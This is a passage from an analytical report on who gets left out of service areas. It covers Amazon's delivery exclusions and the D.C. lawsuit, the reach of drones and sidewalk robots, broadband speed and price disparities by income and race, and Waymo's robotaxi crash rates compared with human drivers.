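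Bloomberg published its analysis on April 21. On April 26, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and the Boston mayor's office said that Amazon was sticking to its policy. About three hours later, the mayor announced that Roxbury would get the service. Amazon then promised the service to the Bronx and the South Side. By May 6, under pressure from the Congressional Black Caucus, it had promised to cover every ZIP code in all 27 areas, according to *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (Vanian, 2016). The promise also applied to any market Amazon entered later, according to Retail Dive.

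Amazon took longer to extend service than to promise it, because it still had to find drivers for each ZIP code. But the expansion needed no new technology, and Amazon, which had offered no timetable in April, in May expected full coverage "shortly." The pledge covered only same-day delivery. In 2017 the local news site DCist found that Amazon's restaurant delivery service, which has since closed, left out parts of Washington.

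### The District of Columbia's lawsuit

One place the restaurant service left out was in a ZIP code later named in a lawsuit. On December 4, 2024, the District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued Amazon over deliveries to 20019 and 20020, two low-income, mostly Black ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River. They include Anacostia, Deanwood, Kenilworth and Fort Dupont, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024).

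The DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* alleges that in June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own branded vans to the two ZIP codes and gave all Prime packages there to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service, knowing that they were often slower. It also alleges that Amazon called this an "exclusion" internally and kept charging the roughly 48,000 Prime members there the full price of $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

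In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 arrived within two days of checkout. In 2023, 25% did in 20019 and 24% in 20020, while the figure for the District as a whole had risen above 74%. Amazon replied that it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products there in two days or less since 2022. Both claims can be true, because Amazon's total doesn't show what share of packages arrived within two days.

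Amazon acknowledged changing its deliveries. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, said the only reason was to protect drivers after "specific and targeted acts" against people delivering Amazon packages (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*). A company source told the Washington Examiner that robbers and carjackers had attacked its drivers several times in the two excluded wards (*Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*, 2024). The newspaper added that these wards had the most carjackings in the city in 2023, twice as many as the year before. That increase came after Amazon's decision, so it could have been a reason to keep the exclusion but not to start it.

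UPS and postal drivers kept delivering in the same streets, often carrying the same packages. Amazon's drivers may have been in more danger because their branded vans are easy to recognise, but Amazon has published no figures to show this. Its 2016 reasons don't fit these two ZIP codes, where nearly half the population had Prime and members had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years.

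The District sued under its consumer protection law because Amazon had kept the change secret. It did not ask the court to decide whether Amazon had discriminated by race, and it accepted that a company may change its operations to protect staff. Its two main claims were that Amazon led current and future members in the two ZIP codes to expect two-day delivery, and that staff told customers who complained that the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were one-off problems.

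Amazon called the claims false and said that customers see an estimated delivery date as they shop, according to Smart Cities Dive. This answers only part of the complaint. The date helps a customer decide whether to buy an item, but someone deciding whether to pay $139 can't learn from it that their deliveries will often be slower than those of their neighbours across the river.

The case ended in a settlement on October 1, 2026. Amazon agreed to refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay the District $1 million in penalties, according to the attorney general's announcement, reprinted by Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *DC AG*. Amazon had already ended the exclusion in April 2026. The settlement doesn't forbid a new exclusion, but it includes safeguards so that customers would know about one when deciding whether to pay for Prime. The allegations were never tested at trial.

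The attorney general said that affected residents would get back nearly half of what they paid during the exclusion. Someone who paid full price for all 46 months would have spent about $530, and half of that is about $265. At that rate, $7.25 million would cover refunds for only about 27,000 people, so many of the 48,000 members probably paid a discounted fee or belonged for only part of the time.

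A coverage map would have shown none of this, because Prime was on sale in both ZIP codes throughout and the difference appeared only in delivery times. Similarly, a district can be inside a robotaxi service area and still have long waits.

The boundaries in both Amazon cases came from company rules about demand, cost and staff safety, and Amazon could remove them by changing the rules. People drove the vans, and people can drive in Roxbury and Anacostia, so neither case is evidence about the limits of autonomous machines.

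### Where drones deliver, and how far they reach

Delivery drones have physical limits, but companies are quickly expanding the areas they serve. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon flew from 11 locations and planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served then. Zipline, which began with longer-range aircraft, served Dallas, Houston, Cleveland and north-west Arkansas. Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, delivers for Walmart in Dallas–Fort Worth, Atlanta and Houston, and has since added central Florida. It plans to fly from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027 and reach over 40 million people (Wing, 2026).

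Drone delivery is still small compared with ordinary delivery. Amazon's drones carried hundreds of thousands of packages in the first eight months of 2026, while the company delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the US.

Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) compares the three main aircraft.

| Company | Operating radius | Heaviest package | How the package reaches the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
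| Amazon | 7.5 miles | 5 pounds | The drone descends to about 13 feet and drops it |
| Wing | 12 miles | 5 pounds | The drone hovers at about 25 feet and lowers it on a tether |
| Zipline | 10 miles | 8 pounds | The drone hovers at about 300 feet and lowers a small craft that steers itself |

Coverage area grows with the square of the radius, so a 7.5-mile radius covers 177 square miles and a 12-mile radius covers 452. The Washington Times (2026) reports a shorter range for Wing's Walmart service, 6 to 10 miles from a participating store. Most likely, the aircraft can deliver up to 12 miles away but the companies offer the service only within 6 to 10, which is the same difference as between an operational design domain and a service area.

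Wind reduces the range further. Suppose a drone flies at 60 mph in still air and its battery lasts 20 minutes, enough to reach a customer 10 miles away and return. If a 20 mph wind blows towards the customer, the drone covers the ground at 80 mph on the way out but only 40 mph on the way back. It spends so much longer flying back that it can reach only 8.9 miles. In a 30 mph wind the limit is 7.5 miles. A company can draw its boundary for windy days and turn away customers whom it could usually serve, or draw it for calm days and be unable to serve those near the edge when the wind rises.

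The weight limit restricts what people can order. A gallon of milk weighs about 8.6 pounds, too much for any of the three aircraft. Darrow noted in 2016 that the neighbourhoods without same-day delivery tended to have few grocery stores and many residents without cars. Drones could bring such households a missing ingredient or a phone charger, but not a week's shopping. Walmart customers without a paid membership also pay a $20 fee per order, more than many of the items cost.

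Drone delivery also requires a suitable place to drop the package. In August 2026 an Amazon drone dropped an order into a customer's swimming pool in Richmond, Texas. Wing's and Zipline's methods are more precise, but Wing still describes lowering packages to a "yard or driveway", and Scientific American describes Zipline's suburban service partly as a test of whether the aircraft can find a backyard. Roughly a quarter of US homes are in buildings with two or more units, and most of them have no yard of their own. DoorDash, which has its own drones, told Sataua that human couriers still handle trips that involve navigating apartment buildings.

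### Sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots leave out different people. Most travel at about walking pace. At 4 mph, a robot takes half an hour to go two miles, so a restaurant that promises delivery within that time can serve at most 13 square miles. An Amazon drone can cover 177. Companies therefore put the robots where restaurants and customers are close together. Serve Robotics began in Hollywood and expanded in 2025 to Miami, Dallas, Atlanta and Chicago, and Starship works largely on university campuses. DoorDash's Dot has a longer range because it is faster and can also use roads and cycle lanes.

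The slower robots can complete a route only if every block is passable, and a missing curb ramp, a broken slab or a row of parked scooters can stop them. If each block has a 99% chance of being passable, a ten-block route works about 90% of the time. At 95%, it works about 60% of the time. Detours would help, but a fairly small difference in sidewalk condition can still put a neighbourhood out of reach. That would hurt poorer districts where the city has neglected repairs and rich suburbs whose builders never laid sidewalks.

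Apartment buildings are less of a problem for sidewalk robots, which can wait at the front entrance. However, the customer has to come down to meet the robot, which excludes some older and disabled people whom a human courier would serve at their own door. Uber plans to choose between couriers, drones and sidewalk robots for each order, so a person one machine cannot reach might be served by another. The people most likely to depend on human couriers live in apartment complexes along wide suburban roads and have neither a yard nor a continuous sidewalk.

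### Are the covered places richer?

The companies' coverage figures count people, towns or stores and do not break them down by income. Wing and Walmart's plan works out to about 148,000 people per store. If the areas around stores did not overlap, that would mean about 1,300 people per square mile with a 6-mile delivery radius or 470 with a 10-mile one. Overlap would raise these densities, but San Francisco has about 18,000 people per square mile, so the plan mostly covers suburbs. Suburbs vary widely in income. Walmart has many stores in modest-income towns and suburbs, so its drones could reach more lower-income households than a service that started downtown.

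Housing type may affect who can get drone delivery more than which suburbs the companies choose. Suppose a hypothetical store has 100,000 people in range, 70,000 in houses and 30,000 in apartments, and that 15% of the people in houses and 40% of those in apartments have low incomes. A map of the area would show everyone as covered, but if the drones serve only houses, they reach 47% of low-income residents and 77% of the others.

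Bloomberg's method would miss this because it works with areas, and here eligibility differs between buildings on the same street. A researcher would have to check individual addresses. Walmart shows the drone option only to customers whose address qualifies, and Wing lets anyone look up an address online. A study could therefore test a random sample of houses and apartments in each census tract and compare the results by income.

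### The four tests on an apartment building

An apartment building a mile from a drone base is a good example for applying the four tests of whether a limit is technical or commercial.

The boundary seems able to move without a new aircraft. Wing says it designed its system for apartment buildings as well as houses, and the drone that lowers a carton into a yard could lower it onto a marked patch of shared lawn if the landlord agreed and there was some open ground. The evidence would be stronger if Wing published a list of the apartment buildings it serves and when it added each one.

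Neither range nor permission to fly is the obstacle, since the drones can already fly in the area. Wing's cruise at 150 to 200 feet and may pass the building on the way to houses beyond it.

Comparing the building with a house next door supports a technical explanation. One customer controls the yard of the house, but residents share the ground around the building, so a package might land near a child or a parked car, or be taken by someone else. A tower that fills its whole plot has no suitable ground.

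Low demand, the reason Amazon gave for excluding Roxbury, does not explain why drone delivery excludes apartment buildings. Human couriers deliver to apartments every day, and drone companies have a commercial reason to serve these buildings, since one landing spot could reach hundreds of customers.

The lack of a safe landing spot does limit drone delivery, but many buildings could add one cheaply. That decision is partly the landlord's, because tenants can't order by drone until the landlord agrees to give up a few square yards of lawn.

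## What does broadband deployment show over a longer period?

Drones and sidewalk robots are too new to show whether the neighbourhoods they miss today will still lack service in ten years. Home broadband has a longer record. American phone companies began replacing copper lines with optical fibre on a large scale in the 2000s, one area at a time, and in 2022 journalists identified who was still waiting. Most of the slowest connections have since been replaced or retired, but poorer places still subscribe less. In Houston, income still predicted upload speed in 2025.

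### Why distance slows a copper line

DSL broadband runs over the pair of copper telephone wires between a home and the phone company's equipment in an exchange building or street cabinet. It sends data on many frequencies at once. All frequencies weaken with distance, and high ones weaken fastest, so longer lines have fewer usable frequencies and carry less data.

A simplified calculation shows how steep the fall is. On ordinary phone wire, the loss in decibels is roughly

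20 × d × √f

where *d* is the length of the line in kilometres and *f* is the frequency in megahertz. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the signal's power to a tenth. Suppose the equipment can read a signal that has lost up to 60 decibels, and that every 3 decibels to spare lets it carry one more bit per second for each hertz. Adding up the data on all the usable frequencies gives about 60 ÷ d² megabits per second (Mbps). A home 1 km from the equipment gets 60 Mbps, one at 2 km gets 15, and one at 4 km gets less than 4. Real lines also vary with the thickness of the wire, the state of the joints and interference from neighbouring lines.

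In 2022 the federal standard for broadband was a download speed of 25 Mbps. In this calculation, a copper line longer than about 1.5 km cannot reach that speed. The phone company can run fibre to a cabinet closer to the home, roughly quadrupling the speed each time it halves the remaining copper, or it can run fibre all the way to the home. Light in a fibre loses well under 1 decibel per kilometre, so distance within a city barely matters.

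Homes farther from the exchange therefore have slower copper lines, but the company decides which homes get fibre first. Digging up a street costs about the same however many residents subscribe, so the company has the same reason as a robotaxi company to start where it expects the most customers.

### What The Markup found in 2022

The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, studied the phone companies AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, as well as EarthLink, which resells service over other companies' lines. *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* reports that all four charged the same price for very different speeds depending on the address, a practice called "tier flattening". At $50 a month, for example, a household offered 5 Mbps pays $10 per megabit, while one offered 200 Mbps pays 25 cents.

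Between April and October 2022, the journalists took a random 10% of the addresses in each of 45 cities and collected more than a million offers for them from the providers' websites. They excluded seven cities from the comparison because speeds did not vary there or because the city was not the largest in its state, which left over 800,000 offers in 38 cities.

They then matched each address to the income and race of its neighbourhood and compared how often each kind of neighbourhood got slow offers. The worst offers went to lower-income areas in nine out of ten cities, and to the least white areas in two-thirds of the cities with enough data to compare. In all 22 cities with digitised copies of the government's 1930s redlining maps, the worst offers fell disproportionately on the redlined districts. Only two of the 38 cities showed none of these disparities.

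A poor district could have slow lines for reasons other than its residents' income, such as a sparse population or the lack of a cable company to compete with the phone company. The journalists therefore used a statistical model to estimate the odds of a slow offer in neighbourhoods with similar population density, numbers of rival wired providers and shares of households that already had broadband. The disparities shrank in some cities but remained in most.

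Adjusting for take-up may hide part of the gap. If a company offers only 5 Mbps in a neighbourhood, fewer people there will subscribe, so low take-up is partly a result of the slow offer. Treating it as an independent cause makes the company's choice look more neutral than it was. The model also left out other possible causes, such as landlords who refuse to let in installers, and this could bias the result in the opposite direction. The model could not show motive.

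The companies denied deliberately giving worse deals to marginalised areas but did not dispute charging the same price for different speeds. CenturyLink's parent company, Lumen, told the public radio programme Marketplace that it does not consider race or ethnicity when providing service, and called the method "deeply flawed". AT&T said the analysis was flawed because it ignored the company's part in the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy that took $30 a month off an eligible household's bill.

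AT&T's reply is about price, but the investigation was about speed. The subsidy cut the $50 plan to $20 for eligible households, whether they got 5 Mbps or 200 Mbps, but did not make slow service faster. Congress let the funding run out in 2024.

*New Report Confirms Cable Broadband Is Deployed Equally*, published by the cable industry's trade association, NCTA, cites a study by the consultancy Vernonburg Group which found that cable reaches people of different incomes and races about equally. Government Technology reported that the study put cable's reach at about 87% of households. The trade association has an interest in this finding, but it is plausible, partly because city franchises for cable television often required companies to wire every neighbourhood. It is also compatible with the 2022 results, which did not cover cable. Many people with a slow phone line could probably have bought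 fast cable, but they did not have the choice between two fast networks that people in other parts of town had.

### Availability has improved most

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, raised its broadband standard to 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads (100/20) in the *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024). The FCC's *Internet Access Services* (2026) gives the share of US homes and businesses where providers reported offering each technology in June 2025.

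| Technology | Any speed | 25/3 Mbps | 100/20 Mbps | 940/500 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 39.4% | 19.5% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Cable | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 5.0% |
| Fibre | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed wireless | 89.7% | 77.6% | 52.8% | 1.9% |
| Any of these | 98.9% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 59.2% |

Copper still reaches two-fifths of locations, but only about one in twelve of those can get 100/20 Mbps over it. The number of connections below 25 Mbps fell from about 16 million in June 2021 to 5 million in June 2025. The FCC (2026) says that 96.9% of Americans can get 100/20 Mbps without a satellite, and that the number who cannot fell by about 43% in two years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026), about 10.6 million people still cannot.

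How much of the 2022 gap remains depends on the speed. Hardly anyone lacks access to 25 Mbps, but at 940/500 Mbps, two-fifths of locations have no provider and another 44% have only one. Nearly all service at that speed runs over fibre, so if phone companies still favour richer areas, the difference will show up at that speed. The FCC doesn't break down its availability figures by income, so they can't show how much of the gap remains.

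The figures also depend on how the FCC counts. Until 2022, it treated a whole census block as served if one address in it was, which would have hidden differences between neighbours. That method would have put fibre coverage in June 2025 at 70% of locations instead of 58%, overstating it by 14 million homes and businesses.

The newer map is more detailed but still relies on what providers report. BroadbandNow, a site that compares internet plans, audited 109,473 addresses and estimated that 26 million Americans lacked wired 100/20 Mbps service, a third more than the FCC's figure of 19.6 million at the time (reported by Telecompetitor). University researchers who query providers' websites found larger errors in a federal subsidy programme for phone companies in rural areas. Only 55% of the homes it covered could get any service, and 33% could get service that met the government's terms, according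 to *Enabling Data-Driven Policymaking Using Broadband-Plan Querying Tool (BQT+)* (2025).

### What speed tests show by income and race

Kalamadi, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Stratifying the Digital Divide*, analysed about 170 million tests that people ran on Ookla's Speedtest between 2021 and 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Central California, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. They grouped the tests by census block group, dropped block groups with fewer than 20 tests, and gave more weight to areas with few tests relative to their population.

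They trained a model to predict each area's speed from nine characteristics, including income, education, race, age and population density. Then they scrambled one characteristic at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. If scrambling income made them much worse, income mattered. As a check, they also scrambled the speeds and kept only results that clearly beat this random baseline.

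Density was by far the best predictor overall. When each region was split into five equal groups of areas by density and the model was run again within each group, density mattered a great deal in the sparsest fifth and very little elsewhere. In the denser groups, income became the most frequent predictor of upload speed, with faster uploads in richer areas. This pattern appeared mostly in Texas, in Dallas from 2022 to 2024 and in Houston in 2024 and 2025.

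Upload speed is a good indicator of the old divide between copper and fibre, because most cable service is slow at uploading. But speed test results depend on the plan a household bought as well as the lines in its street. Better-off people may pay for faster plans, and the data can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the lines.

The results on race partly conflict with the 2022 findings. In San Antonio in 2025, areas with a below-average share of white residents had a mean download speed of 407 Mbps, compared with 375 Mbps in the rest. In Los Angeles, areas with an above-average Hispanic share were faster, at 376 Mbps compared with 351 Mbps. Areas with more Black residents had longer delays in Houston in 2022 and 2023 and in San Antonio in 2022. This result does not appear in later years, which is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because the study reports only the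 strongest predictor in each case and discards models that explain little.

These are averages from people who chose to run a test, and the weighting cannot correct for richer residents testing more often than their neighbours. Still, a 32 Mbps difference between two speeds above 370 Mbps is small compared with the 2022 gap between under 25 Mbps and over 200 Mbps. Speeds within Los Angeles continue to vary widely, from 42 to 584 Mbps across block groups in 2025.

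### The same price takes more of a smaller income

Broadband takes up a larger share of income in poorer places, even where prices are nearly equal. *Broadband Affordability* (Nair, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found an average lowest price of $58.50 a month in low- and moderate-income tracts, or 2.43% of median income. In richer tracts it was $61.74, or 0.51%. The FCC's benchmark for affordability is 2%.

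Nair used the prices that the journalists collected in 2022, so the study doesn't measure changes since then. It also covers only the providers they chose. Nair concludes that people in Bridgeport, Connecticut, are limited to copper, but the price data do not include cable, and by June 2025 providers reported offering 100/20 at more than 99% of Connecticut's locations.

Prices have fallen since. Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, cites figures from USTelecom, the phone companies' trade association, that put the drop at more than 17% for entry-level plans and nearly 5% for gigabit plans. The end of the subsidy may matter more to poorer households. With the $30 discount, a family earning $30,000 a year would have paid $30 a month for a $60 plan, or 1.2% of its income. Without the discount, it would pay about $50, or 2%, even after a 17% price cut. More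 than 23 million households received the discount, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report* quotes Ookla's view that its end probably widened the divide.

### Who subscribes

Take-up probably varies more with income than availability does. The FCC ranked counties by median household income and divided them into ten equal groups. The poorest group averaged 0.42 home connections of at least 100/20 per household, compared with 0.79 in the richest.

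Puerto Rico lowers the figure for the poorest group. It has 78 of the 3,235 counties, nearly all of them among the poorest, and the ratio is 0.40 or lower in all of them. Without them, the poorest group's ratio would be about 0.50, close to the 0.53 of the next group up, but the gap with the richest counties would still be large. The figures are also for whole counties, and a poor county may have fewer connections because providers offer less there, because residents cannot pay, or both.

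Household surveys are better suited to this question. SHADAC, a health policy research centre at the University of Minnesota, found that the gap in broadband subscriptions between households earning under $25,000 and those earning over $50,000 narrowed from 2019 to 2024. Some of that narrowing may come from households that connect only by phone, because the Census Bureau usually counts a mobile data plan as a broadband subscription. Nair found that 26.7% of households in the tracts where broadband was least affordable relied on mobile devices alone.

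The Bronx shows how far use can lag behind coverage. Almost all of Verizon's offers in New York in 2022 were fast, so copper was not the obstacle. Yet Gothamist (2025) reported that a quarter of Bronx families had no broadband at home. One woman in the article had applied to college on a phone that sometimes froze or lost its connection. In Nair's data, the average lowest price was $69 a month in the Bronx and $50 in Manhattan, where median income is twice as high.

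The FCC's August 2026 deployment report left out affordability and adoption, which the 2024 edition had included. The FCC's reason was that the law requires it to report only on deployment. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, accepted that Congress required no more but called the omission a policy decision and disagreed with it. Whatever the law requires, someone who relies on the annual report would see a gap that has nearly closed.

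### City and countryside

The rural gap is wider and has a simpler cause, which is that a mile of cable passes fewer homes in the countryside and copper lines there are longer. The share of rural Americans without 100/20 Mbps service fell by over 44% in two years, according to the FCC, but only 87.6% of people on tribal lands had that service. The Vernonburg study found that Native Americans on tribal land had less access than others at every income level.

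Measured speeds improved later than availability. Ookla found that the gap between urban and rural users widened in 32 states during 2024. In Washington State, 68% of urban users and 31% of rural users got 100/20 Mbps. The gap narrowed in the second half of 2025, and the number of states where at least 60% of users got those speeds rose from 38 to 45 in six months (TelecomLead's *US Broadband Speeds Surge in H2 2025*). BroadbandNow found that price is also a problem in rural areas that already have the infrastructure (Broadband Breakfast's *Rural States Struggling with Affordable Broadband Access* (2025)).

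Satellites may not close the rural gap, even though providers report offering 100/20 by satellite at 99.7% of locations. Users share each satellite's capacity, so service slows where many people sign up. Starlink, the main provider, delivered 100/20 in only 44.7% of cases in Ookla's data. Gomez cites an estimate that satellites may fail to deliver those speeds where there are more than 6.66 households per square mile, and notes that Starlink has charged new customers in crowded areas up to $1,500. As with Tesla customers in Austin, a person can be on the coverage map and still have poor service because too many people share too little capacity.

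Sparsely populated areas can have good broadband. In North Dakota, one of the most sparsely populated states, 46 of the 53 counties have more than 0.8 fast connections per household, a level that only about one in six counties nationally reaches. Small local phone companies, many of them cooperatives owned by their customers, built much of the fibre there with help from federal money. A cooperative that aims to serve its members can choose to cover very different areas from a company that ranks areas by profit, even when the cost per mile is the same.

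### What carries over to robotaxis

Early service boundaries can last a long time without anyone defending them. About twenty years after large-scale fibre building began, fibre reached 58% of locations. Phone companies could have reproduced redlining maps without looking at them, because ranking districts by expected subscribers would have put many of the same ones last, as with Amazon's 2016 delivery map. Robotaxi companies that choose areas from past ride-hailing trips could repeat the pattern, because those records understate demand where service was poor.

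Recent broadband deployment suggests that service boundaries can also expand quickly. The number of connections below 25 Mbps fell by two-thirds in four years, helped by fixed wireless, which sends a signal from a mast and needs no digging. Fixed wireless now offers 100/20 Mbps at more than half of all locations. Cheaper mapping and validation could similarly speed up the expansion of robotaxi service. But fixed wireless is slower than fibre, and the last districts to get robotaxis may likewise get a more limited service.

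Equal prices can also hide unequal service. A robotaxi company could charge two riders $15 for the same 10-minute trip while one waits 4 minutes and the other waits 20. The price would look fair, but the second rider's journey would take 30 minutes instead of 14. Amazon's Prime fee in Washington, D.C., and broadband tier flattening both charged customers the same price for different service.

The 2022 investigation's method would also work well for robotaxis. Researchers could pick random addresses inside a service area, check the app for a ride of the same length from each one at the same hours, and record the fare and quoted wait. They would need many readings because waits change by the minute, unlike the speed of a copper line. Comparing the results by tract income would show whether people in poorer districts pay the same fares for longer waits. The results would also account for people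 who see a long wait and never book.

### Where the comparison fails

A phone company that has laid fibre in a rich district cannot move it to a poor one, so it can correct that choice only by spending the same money again. A robotaxi company can send cars to another district the same day if it has already mapped and validated the streets. Its depots and chargers are harder to move, but they serve a wide area. A robotaxi boundary that lasts twenty years would therefore need a different explanation, such as low demand or a fleet that is always too small.

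The opposite is true of service that people already have. Once a company has paid for fibre, it gains little by cutting off a street that is less profitable than expected, so households there keep their connection. A company can withdraw vehicles overnight, as Amazon did with its vans in two ZIP codes in 2022 and Waymo did with its cars in downtown Los Angeles during the 2025 protests. The FCC updates its broadband map twice a year, which is often enough for cables. A robotaxi map updated twice a year could miss a withdrawal that lasted for months.

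Connecting one house to fibre takes almost nothing from the house next door, but different areas share the same robotaxis, so a car waiting in Torrance is not available in Inglewood.

A fibre line is fully useful to the household that has it even if the next town has none. A robotaxi trip must start and end inside the service area, so each added district also makes the service more useful to existing riders. This gives the company a commercial reason, which phone companies never had, to fill gaps in its coverage.

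People outside a robotaxi area usually have more alternatives than people outside a fibre network, at least for now. They may own a car, and many can call an Uber or take a bus. They can mostly keep getting around as before, unless nearby robotaxis draw away the drivers and bus passengers that those services depend on. For broadband at 100/20 Mbps, 21% of US homes and businesses have only one ground-based provider and another 4% have none, so being left out of one phone company's fibre network can mean years with a single supplier.

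## Who bears the risks and costs?

Robotaxis use public streets, so they affect pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers who never order one, whereas fibre affects only the homes it reaches or misses. Robotaxis also compete with people who drive for a living. Crash records up to mid-2026 show large safety gains for riders and the people around them. Extra traffic and drivers' lost income are harder to measure, and hardly any of the figures separate rich districts from poor ones.

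### Riders

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
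|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The difference in the first row, 3.1 crashes per million miles, comes to 841 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. In September 2026 Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury, on the cautious assumption that each of those crashes would have hurt at least one person. But the figure also depends on a human otherwise having driven every mile, and the cars drove many of them empty.

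The airbag rate for the Waymo itself is the closest measure of a rider's own danger. The danger on any one trip is small whether a human or Waymo is driving. Someone who takes 100 rides a year of 3.4 miles each, about the average length in California, has roughly a 1 in 780 chance of being in an injury crash that year at the human rate and 1 in 4,400 at Waymo's.

### How the comparison with human drivers works

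Waymo gets its own crash data from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate it compares itself with in two ways. First, it raises the rate to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Second, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting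 human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Neither step accounts for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison understates their advantage.

The benchmark also covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low". A study by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, answers part of this objection by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in the newest cars. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive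 drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and Waymo says it has no exact figure.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reviewed federal reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies at the time had to report contact as slight as a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes.

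Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the institute did not account for unreported human crashes or adjust for location within each city. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their similar results are good evidence that the reduction is real.

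The results for single cities are less certain. The institute's rates imply a 76% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%, and a 77% reduction in Los Angeles, compared with Waymo's 65%. The institute counted only five Waymo injury crashes in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles, so one more crash in either city would noticeably change that city's result. It found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

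Nearly half the Waymos in those 64 crashes were empty, so they had no passengers to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars on injury rates, using crashes from every company that reports to NHTSA. Someone got hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, 44% of those in which the driverless car had a passenger, and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. This affects only how harmful a crash is, so it does not weaken the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often.

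The evidence does not extend to other operators, so Tesla and Zoox riders have no comparable crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Much of the danger that remains for riders comes from other drivers. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. On July 26, 2026, a car struck a pedestrian in Pico-Union, a low-income district of central Los Angeles, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Two riders reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

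### Other people inside the line

People who never order a ride also benefit from the safety gain. Waymo estimates 87 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 56 fewer with cyclists and 36 fewer with motorcyclists. Together these are more than a fifth of the estimated 841 avoided injury crashes, and many of the others would have hurt people in other cars. But the gain is an average, and robotaxis can still injure people outside them. In 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

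#### Crashes in San Francisco

In *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*, Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025) mapped 496 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in San Francisco between 2019 and 2024, using the reports that companies file with California's DMV. The crashes clustered around downtown. About 70% happened at intersections, and nearly 83% caused minor damage or none.

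The data set does not include mileage, so the crash counts cannot show whether robotaxis are most dangerous downtown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars had 300 crashes in 10 million miles downtown and 100 crashes in 2 million miles in a residential district. Downtown would have three times as many crashes, but the residential district would have the higher rate, 50 crashes per million miles compared with 30. The timing of the crashes in the study suggests that the counts follow the amount of driving. Crashes dropped in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic emptied the streets, and again at the end of 2023, after the robotaxi company Cruise took its driverless cars off the road.

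The cluster is also weak evidence about technology or income. In 43.8% of the crashes, a person was driving with the automation off. Downtown San Francisco includes the Financial District and, a few blocks away, the Tenderloin, one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Many of the people on downtown streets live elsewhere. The map does show which streets had the crashes, which is useful to the people who work there and to the city's traffic engineers.

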